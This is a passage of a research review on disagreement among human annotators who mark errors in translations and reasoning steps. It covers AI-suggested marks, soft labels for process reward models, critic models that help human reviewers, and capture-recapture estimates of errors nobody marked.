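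When translators saw both versions, they were far more likely to treat a shared error the same way. The improvement extended to translations they hadn't seen together, which suggests that comparing versions made their standards more consistent. They also found some errors they had missed under ordinary MQM.

The large gains were in each person's consistency across translations, though. The study compared people only on which translation they preferred, and that gain was small for Chinese–English, so it doesn't show that side-by-side marking helps different people mark the same places. The researchers collected the ordinary marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, so the markers' experience may explain some of the improvement. The method also needs at least two versions of a text, which someone checking a single report or student essay doesn't have.

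Another remedy is to ask annotators to make fewer decisions. ESA does this by leaving out error categories, and Kocmi and colleagues found it 32% faster than MQM. Without the categories, the developer learns less about what kinds of error a system makes.

### Longer texts

People seem to agree less on overall scores for longer texts. In *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, Castilho (2021) started with a study of four professional translators and found the lowest agreement for whole documents.

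*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) confirmed this with larger sets of scores from WMT. Annotators agreed less on a document's single score than on the average of its segment scores, though averaging probably explains part of the difference. In the 2020 data, agreement also fell as documents got longer, while in the 2019 data it leveled off for the longest ones.

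Dividing a text into smaller units may limit the effect of length on agreement. In *HUME* (2016), annotators judged predefined units within translated sentences, and agreement did not noticeably fall as sentences got longer. When annotators instead compared translations side by side, agreement on the better one was highest for the shortest third of the segments. An annotator who judges units one at a time doesn't have to search a long sentence or weigh its good and bad parts against each other.

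None of these results shows that agreement on where errors are falls as texts get longer. Two annotators are less likely to produce identical lists of marks for a long text because they have more chances to differ. But F1 need not fall if they read page ten as carefully as page one. A direct test would have people mark the same passages both alone and inside a much longer text.

Annotators who judge short units without seeing the surrounding text may leave errors unmarked, as Castilho suspected. To avoid this, annotators can judge one segment at a time with the full document on screen, as they do in ESA. This was also faster in the study by Kim and colleagues, taking 61 seconds per segment compared with 76 for isolated segments.

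Context had little effect on agreement in that study. Alpha for the scores on single segments was 0.17 without context and 0.15 with it. For whole documents, it was 0.15 without context and 0.19 with it. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Kim and colleagues suggest that annotators used the context differently on individual segments but reached similar overall impressions.

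### Marks suggested by AI

An AI system can mark possible errors first and leave people to correct its work. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had GPT-4 mark errors in English–German translations from WMT 2023. Professional translators deleted, changed or added marks and then gave each segment a score. The researchers compared the results with ordinary ESA.

| Measure | ESA | ESA with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
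| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per mark | 71 | 31 |
| Correlation between annotators, scores they gave | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between annotators, scores calculated from marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The time per mark fell by more than half, but mainly because there were more marks, since the time per segment fell by only a tenth. GPT-4 alone had produced 1.51 marks per segment, so most of the final marks probably began as its suggestions.

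The higher agreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Two annotators who accepted every suggestion without reading the translation would produce identical marks. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the shared suggestions explain the large gain in agreement for calculated scores. They think seeing the same marks also explains much of the gain for the scores annotators chose themselves. The assisted scores also came closer to WMT's MQM scores for single segments, which is better evidence that they improved. Their Kendall's tau was 0.29, compared with about 0.24 for ordinary ESA.

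Annotators didn't accept all of the AI's marks. Zouhar and colleagues repeated the ESA study's random-word test, leaving the random words unmarked as though the AI had missed them. Annotators marked these words 71% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary ESA. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks just before seeing such an example and 73% just after. They made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't gradually stop checking.

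That test used errors that the AI had failed to mark. *MQM Re-Annotation* tested the opposite case, in which the existing marks are wrong. The researchers chose one document per language pair and added false major-error marks to one- or two-word stretches that none of the three original annotators had marked. Reviewers kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German, and altered another 4–5% without deleting them.

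Reviewers differed widely in how many of the false marks they kept. The median reviewer kept 8.8% for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German, but one English–German reviewer kept 78.8%. The false marks were placed at random, so many must have been easy to recognize. A capable AI system's mistakes would usually be more plausible, and people might accept them more often.

Correcting a tool's output can also pull experienced people toward its answers. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* tested this with labels for the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. Some annotators started from scratch, and others corrected the output of one of two programs. Both programs scored about 82% when measured against the labels made from scratch, but 89% and 88% when measured against the corrected versions of their own output. When the versions differed, judges who didn't know how each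 was made usually preferred the one made from scratch.

AI marks can improve human ones. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translators revised marks made by two AI systems. The researchers used marks that only people had made and revised as the standard, so copying the AI couldn't raise agreement by itself. In almost every comparison, translators who started from AI marks matched this standard better than those who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

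Those translators had many errors to add, because in their first round people had marked 2.7 times as many as the AI systems. For every 100 marks the AI had made, they added 174 for Chinese–English and 202 for English–German. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, by contrast, the AI marked more than three times as many errors as people working alone. Annotators added nothing to 88% of the segments the AI left unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed little, but people may also search less carefully when a segment has no marks.

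Stronger models should suggest better marks than the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 systems in these studies, but people who see the same suggestions will still agree partly because of those suggestions. Researchers can check for this by giving some annotators no suggestions or suggestions from a different model. They should also avoid using a model to help judge its own output. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, annotators with AI assistance ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. It also ranked first by GPT-4's own marks, and the researchers warn of a bias toward systems built on the same model.

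### Adding annotators

If individual annotators are inconsistent, researchers can average the judgments of several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Suppose that a share r of the variation in one annotator's scores reflects real differences between texts and the rest, 1 − r, is random error. Averaging k annotators leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

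reliability = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Under these assumptions, r is also the correlation between two single annotators. For r = 0.30, the formula gives:

| Number of annotators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The first few annotators help most. Going from one to three adds 0.26, while going from ten to 21 adds only 0.09. For the ordinary ESA scores in the study by Zouhar and colleagues, where r was 0.38, averaging two annotators should give about 0.55, slightly more than the 0.53 that one annotator reached with AI marks. Using two annotators would cost twice as much, but the gain wouldn't depend on both people seeing the same AI suggestions.

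The formula assumes that annotators are equally reliable, that they measure the same thing and that their mistakes are independent. Independence is the weakest assumption. If everyone tends to overlook the same subtle error, the formula treats their shared failure as a real property of the text. Mistakes also become less independent when annotators talk to each other or see the same AI suggestions.

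The formula applies to scores, but researchers can adapt it to marks by recording the share of annotators who marked each word. Those shares become more stable with more annotators, but the marks may still be split between several places. If a third of all annotators would mark "1932", a third "a decade" and a third "1952", a hundred annotators will reproduce that split more precisely than ten will.

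Researchers need a rule for combining several people's marks into one set of spans. Nye and colleagues tried several rules on the crowd workers' marks and compared the results with the experts' marks, word by word. For descriptions of patients, a majority vote had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.51. A statistical model that estimated each worker's reliability and took account of word order had a lower precision, 0.72, but a recall of 0.76, and its F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the majority vote. For outcomes, the same model found more of the words the experts had marked but included so many extra ones that its F1 was slightly lower than the majority vote's.

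These combined marks were much better than would be expected given how little the workers agreed. An individual worker's F1 against the combined marks averaged only 0.30 for patients and 0.10 for outcomes. The researchers didn't compare individual workers with the experts on the same measure, so it's unclear exactly how much combining the marks helped.

Adding annotators isn't always the best use of a budget. Riley and colleagues found that one annotator per document gave more stable rankings of translation systems than two annotators on half as many documents. The reason is easiest to see with a fixed budget of B annotations and k annotators per document, which leaves B/k documents. Let D be the variance between documents in the difference between two systems, and E the variance of one annotator's random error in judging that difference. If the errors are independent, the variance of the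 average difference is

(D + E/k) / (B/k) = (kD + E) / B

For ranking systems, it is better to spend a fixed budget on more texts than on more annotators per text, because covering fewer texts makes the ranking less certain. Someone who needs to find the errors in one particular report can't average over other reports, so they have to pay for more people to read that one.

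## Using disputed error locations to oversee AI systems

Developers use error marks to train models, to test automatic error finders and to show human reviewers where to look. Training on exact positions requires the most accurate marks, because a misplaced mark penalizes the model for text that was correct. Testing can tolerate more disagreement if several people have marked the same texts. Marks for human reviewers only need to point to roughly the right passage.

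### When a penalty falls on a sound step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train another model. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained an influential early process reward model on human judgments of single steps, and released those judgments as a dataset called PRM800K. The same year, Wu, Hu and colleagues applied a similar idea to long answers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method gives a reward after each segment, such as a sentence, instead of one reward for the whole answer.

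The usual training method compares the model's score r for a step with a label y, which is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

In the invented solution about multiples of 3 and 5, step 3 gives a correct number without justifying it, and step 4 gives the wrong total. An annotator who names step 3 as the first error labels it 0, while one who names step 4 has accepted step 3 and so labels it 1. If the model scores step 3 at 0.9, the loss is 2.30 with a label of 0 and 0.11 with a label of 1. A developer who hired only the stricter annotator would therefore heavily penalize the model for giving a high score to a step that the other annotator considers sound. Pairs of annotators in the physics pilot chose the same first wrong step only 43% of the time, so such conflicts could be common in difficult material.

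*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* has a formula for how much random labeling mistakes disturb training. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) considers a model that has already learned the correct probability q that a step is sound. If a share η of the labels flip at random, the average squared size of each further adjustment is proportional to

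(1 − 4η) × q(1 − q) + η

Suppose a model correctly predicts the probability q that a step will be labelled sound. When q = 0.99, flipping 10% of the labels at random raises the expected squared error of that prediction from 0.0099 to 0.106. When q = 0.5, the error stays at 0.25. Careless labels therefore add far more error on easy steps than on steps where opinion is split.

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, a simplification the paper acknowledges. But annotators often differ systematically. An annotator who always rejects unexplained steps will teach the model to reject them too, and more labels from the same person won't correct this.

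### Soft labels, tolerance windows and larger units

A soft label is a fraction between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who accepted a step. Suppose ten annotators look for the first error in the invented solution. Two choose step 1, three choose step 3 and five choose step 4.

| Step | Annotators who reached it | Annotators who accepted it | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
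| 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |

The loss is smallest when the model's score for each step equals the soft label, so no single annotator's choice decides the penalty. But the strictest annotators drop out first, so the labels for later steps come from more lenient people. Using ten annotators per solution would also be very expensive.

Many developers avoid the cost of human labeling by using Monte Carlo labels. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's soft label. A hard label instead marks the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that both kinds of label can be wrong, because a capable model may repair a wrong step and still reach the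 right answer, while a weak model may fail after a correct step. Recent work on noisy step labels mostly addresses these mistakes rather than disagreement between people, though some of the remedies could help with both.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found that when a model was confident on a problem but its labels misplaced the first error, they usually put it too late and not far away. They therefore use a tolerance window, which applies soft labels to the two steps before the marked error and hard labels elsewhere. If the labels put the first error at step 7, steps 5 and 6 get soft labels. Suppose that three of eight continuations from step 6 succeed, and that the model solves the problem 75% of the time when it starts from scratch. The label for step 6 is

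(3/8) / 0.75 = 0.5

With a hard label, the step would have counted as fully sound. Dividing by 0.75 makes the label depend less on how capable the labeling model is. A window of two steps worked better than no window or one that covered the whole solution. For human labels, the window should probably extend in both directions, since people can mark an error too early or too late.

Ding and colleagues compared a reward model trained this way with one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The table shows how often each located the first error in faulty ProcessBench solutions and how often it accepted correct ones. F1 here combines the two percentages.

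| Problems | Human labels: errors located | Human labels: correct accepted | F1 | SCAN: errors located | SCAN: correct accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9 |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 | 58.6% | 73.6% | 65.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 | 44.2% | 47.8% | 45.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 | 37.8% | 53.1% | 44.2 |

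SCAN's average F1 is higher, at 59.1 against 56.5, and Ding and colleagues conclude that it surpasses human labels. But its advantage comes entirely from the two easier collections. On the two hardest, SCAN's model marked about half of the correct solutions as wrong. A developer who used it to train another model on such problems would penalize a lot of sound reasoning.

Xie and colleagues clean the labels instead. They use a language model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step in question, and they stop counting those as evidence that the step was sound. This raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. They then let the reward model replace labels that differed sharply from its own scores, which raised F1 to 57.4. This second stage works if most sharp disagreements are labeling mistakes, but it would also replace a correct label that the model was consistently wrong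 about.

Choosing between finished answers requires much less accuracy in locating errors. Ding and colleagues had several reward models pick the best of eight answers to each problem. At locating errors, the model trained on PRM800K had an F1 score of 56.5, while RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B had 26.6. Yet the answers they picked were right 69.3% and 69.0% of the time, respectively, and taking the most common answer gave 68.7%.

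Annotators can also label larger units. If steps 3 and 4 form one block, an annotator who chose step 3 agrees with one who chose step 4. But penalizing the block also penalizes any correct work in it, so it makes sense to use the smallest unit on which annotators agree reliably.

### Training on marks made by models

Some translation researchers have stopped training error finders on human marks. In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) had the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B produce 256 sets of error marks for each translation and kept the set that agreed best with the others. They trained the model on these consensus marks, then repeated the process with the improved model.

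For comparison, they trained the same model on human MQM marks for the same translations and tested both versions against human marks from WMT 2024. The table shows results after two rounds, using the same training method for both kinds of mark.

| Training | Agreement on ranking systems | Agreement on ranking single translations | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.396 |
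| Human marks | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.454 |
| Model-made marks | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.560 |

The model trained on model-made marks predicted people's marks better than the model trained on other people's marks. One explanation is that human marks reflect each annotator's habits and oversights, while a consensus of 256 attempts filters out many of the model's own oddities. The model trained on human marks may also have learned to overlook errors. It made about 17,200 marks on the test translations, where human annotators had made 24,500. A version trained on model-made marks by a different method made 35,600, so part of the gap in F1 may come from how many marks each version makes.

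The gains don't show that the new marks are more correct, because a mistake that appears in most of the 256 attempts will survive, just as human annotators can agree on a wrong answer. A third round of training lowered agreement on how to rank systems, although F1 for spans rose with two of the three training methods. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the model's attempts had become too similar for further rounds to help much. They also acknowledge that they used the same measure, a variant of F1, to choose the marks and test the result, although ordinary F1 rose too. They used one base model and one year's test data.

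The study supports replacing human marks as training material, at least for this task, but it relied on human marks to check whether the replacement worked.

Developers at the AI company Cohere made a similar decision, switching from human error labels to marks from a strong language model. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that training on human labels alone was only marginally better than their baseline. They suspect inconsistent annotation was the reason, but give no figures for this comparison.

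Their translation training also uses error marks without depending on their exact boundaries. One model marks the errors in a draft and another corrects them, repeating until no major error remains or they have done this ten times. The developers then train the translation model to prefer the corrected version to the draft. If a mark covers "a decade" when "1952" is wrong, the correcting model can still repair the sentence, and the training compares whole translations.

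### Human agreement as a reference point

A developer who tests an error finder needs to know how well a person would do on the same task. An F1 of 0.4 against one annotator's marks is poor if a second annotator scores 0.8 and good if the second annotator scores 0.4. In the WMT25 results, the second annotator's score ranged from 0.12 to 0.93 across languages, so a single target for all languages would make no sense.

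Agreement between people is not an upper limit, though. Suppose that two annotators each find a random 60% of the errors in a text and make no false marks. Their F1 against each other is 0.60. A perfect system would find every error, including the 40% that a given annotator missed, so its F1 against that annotator would be

2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

A system can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other without being any better at finding errors. Suppose half of all annotators would mark "a decade" in the bridge sentence, 30% would mark "1952" and 20% would mark "1932". Two random annotators will choose the same place 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but a system that always marks "a decade" will match a random annotator 50% of the time.

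Adjudicated labels can show whether a system is better than individual people. Against a complete and correct list of errors, the perfect system in the example would score 1, and each annotator would score 0.75. This works only if the reviewers can settle each case from evidence, such as a proof or a source document, and also look for errors that everyone missed. A majority vote doesn't meet these conditions. In the StorySumm study, a system scored against the freelancers' labels would have lost points for finding the 25 faulty summaries they had accepted. If averaging bias also affects the labels, a system that doesn't penalize small errors will gain points.

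*AlphaDiana* (2026) uses human agreement as a reference point for labels of error type, not location. Two people and the model GPT-5.6-sol classified errors in AI agents' solutions to reasoning problems. On 347 decisions that passed a screen for shared evidence, the model's labels matched the people's 86.7% of the time, and the people's labels matched each other 85.0% of the time. On the larger sample, the model's labels matched one person's 84.5% of the time and the other's 91.5%. Given this 7-point difference between the two people, the model's 1.7-point lead on the screened decisions is weak evidence about whether it is better than either of them.

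Testing against several people gives a more stable result. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested error finders on translations that six professional editors had each corrected, counting every changed word as an error. When one editor was scored against the others, F1 averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. Whether the best automatic system matched the editors depended on the measure. Its F1 was 0.37, even with its cutoff chosen to fit the human labels. Its average precision, which summarizes results over all cutoffs, was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the average editor.

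When Sarti and colleagues used only one editor's changes as the standard, the confidence intervals of the best systems largely overlapped, and another editor's changes could have ranked the systems differently. They recommend using several sets of human labels.

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) take the stricter view that tasks on which people can't label errors reliably are unsuitable for testing error finders. They designed three tasks on which people can judge objectively whether a response contains an error. Scores on these tasks are easier to trust, but a developer who tests only on them won't learn how a system handles awkward style or missing background, where people disagree most.

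Some tests of AI systems don't need exact error locations. Thellmann and colleagues used four language models' error marks to estimate how much translation mistakes lower AI systems' scores on translated exam questions. The models' F1 scores against human-marked spans ranged from 0.13 to 0.55, yet in the full analysis all four sets of marks gave an estimated drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points. The estimate depended mainly on whether a question contained an error.

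Researchers increasingly use models to locate errors. For *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in failed solutions by quoting the faulty passages. If a quotation didn't match the text exactly, the researchers' software prompted the model again. For *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in mathematical solutions.

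The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to mark later errors even when they depended on earlier ones, while Opus 5.5's instructions excluded steps that followed correctly from an earlier wrong result. The two sets of labels therefore can't be pooled, however capable the models are. An exact quotation also proves only that the passage exists, not that it contains an error, so someone still has to check a sample of the marks.

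### Pointing a reviewer to a suspect passage

When a person makes the final decision, a mark only has to draw that person's attention to the error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI with an early critic based on GPT-4. The critic quoted suspect passages in code written by ChatGPT and commented on each one. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the locations of these errors were known. The critic caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

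The AI critic reported more imaginary bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and removed the ones they considered wrong wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its comments found a serious one 24% of the time. When other people rated flawless answers again without the critic's comments, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and the reviewers had read its argument. The researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines, where quoting a single passage might not help much.

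*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested error highlights on professional translators. In the main task, 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a trained error finder, the translation model's own uncertainty, or changes that at least two of three earlier editors had made.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. The human-made highlights best predicted where translators would edit, but they led to only modestly better translations than the automatic ones. Different kinds of highlight overlapped by 15–39%, but agreement on which characters to change averaged 73% across the groups. The translators evidently read the whole text and corrected much the same things whichever words were highlighted.

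Highlights did help with serious mistakes. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than those without. This result is based on few corrections, because there were only three translators per condition in each language. Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

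Highlights can also cause unnecessary changes through anchoring. Italian translators who saw human-made highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters, while those who worked without highlights changed 18% of the same characters. The figures for Dutch were 26% and 28%, so the effect didn't appear in that language. The Italian translators who saw no highlights were still six times as likely to change those characters as the rest of the text, which suggests that the highlights mostly marked real problems.

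When people use highlighted errors to oversee an AI system, an extra word in a highlight takes only a moment to read, while a missed error may go uncorrected. Developers should therefore care more about what share of the errors is highlighted than about exactly where each highlight starts and ends. Boundaries do matter when two distant passages contradict each other, because a reviewer who sees only one of them may find nothing wrong with it.

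### Estimating the errors nobody marked

Two independent sets of marks can also help a reviewer decide whether to keep looking. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

total ≈ ab / c

Suppose A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 match. A found 10 of B's 15, so A seems to find about two thirds of all errors. If A's 20 errors are two thirds of the total, there are about 30. The two proofreaders have found 25 different errors between them, which leaves about 5 unseen. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number unseen directly:

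unseen ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c = 10 × 5 / 10 = 5

The result depends heavily on the rule for matching marks. If five of the ten matches have slightly different boundaries and a stricter rule rejects them, only five matches remain.

| | 10 matches | 5 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Different errors found | 25 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 60 |
| Estimated unseen | 5 | 30 |

The estimate of unseen errors is now six times as high, although the text and the proofreaders are the same. A rule that is too lenient can make the estimate too low, and it falls to zero if all 15 of B's marks happen to touch one of A's. Someone should therefore read the marks to decide which ones refer to the same error.

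The estimate also assumes that the proofreaders work independently and that, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* specifies, each has the same chance of finding every error. Real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors, which each proofreader finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each finds 22 errors, and they have about 16.6 in common. The estimated total is 22² / 16.6, or about 29, but the true total is 60. The estimate is too low because the proofreaders mostly find the same easy errors, so they seem to have found nearly everything.

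Software engineers call the method capture–recapture, which is also the name of the technique biologists use to count animals. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its first use in software inspections to 1992. Several inspectors look for faults in a document, and according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the estimated number of faults helps them decide whether to stop or continue.

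Capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate of zero remaining errors from only two annotators is therefore weak evidence that reading can stop. If they produce an estimate of 30, more reading is probably worthwhile unless mismatched boundaries or false marks explain the figure.

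An AI system could be one of the inspectors, but the human inspectors must work without seeing its marks. If they saw them, more of their marks would match the AI's, which would lower the estimate.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

When annotators mark an error in different places, some researchers treat the disagreement as noise around one correct answer and remove it by voting, averaging or adjudication. Others keep every annotator's marks because several answers may be valid.

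Sarti and colleagues' study of automatic error finders offers some support for keeping disputed error locations. The researchers counted how many editors had changed each word and compared the counts with the systems' scores. The correlation rose as they included more editors, and they conclude that the scores reflect real differences of opinion. But averaging away random mistakes would also raise the correlation, so the result doesn't show whether the editors disagreed because of differences of opinion or mistakes.

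The better argument for keeping conflicting marks comes from errors with several repairs. If annotators split evenly between "1932", "a decade" and "1952", a vote has to choose one place arbitrarily. Averaging isn't much better. Suppose a model must pick one place to mark and gives "a decade" a probability of 0.9 and each date 0.05. Training it to match the annotators' average gives a loss of

−(log 0.9 + log 0.05 + log 0.05) / 3 = 2.03

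This penalizes the model for being confident, although it has chosen a defensible place. A loss that accepts any of the three places is

−log(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0

People who see disagreement as noise can reply that many conflicts don't reflect valid alternatives. In the re-annotation study, translators who revised their own annotations marked many errors they had first missed, so those omissions weren't a different opinion. A developer who preserves such omissions as legitimate opinions will teach a model to overlook errors. The more permissive loss has a similar weakness, since it gives full credit for matching a mistaken mark.

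The right way to handle conflicting error marks depends on the kind of conflict, which the positions of the marks don't reveal. Annotators could find out by reviewing each other's marks and the reasons for them. If an annotator accepts that another's mark identifies an error they had missed, it belongs on the list. If both agree that their marks reflect different ways to repair the same error, the dataset should record the marks as alternatives. If they still disagree about whether anything is wrong, a soft label can preserve the disagreement. The review would take extra time, and some annotators might accept a mark just because someone else had made it. Including a few false marks would help check for this.
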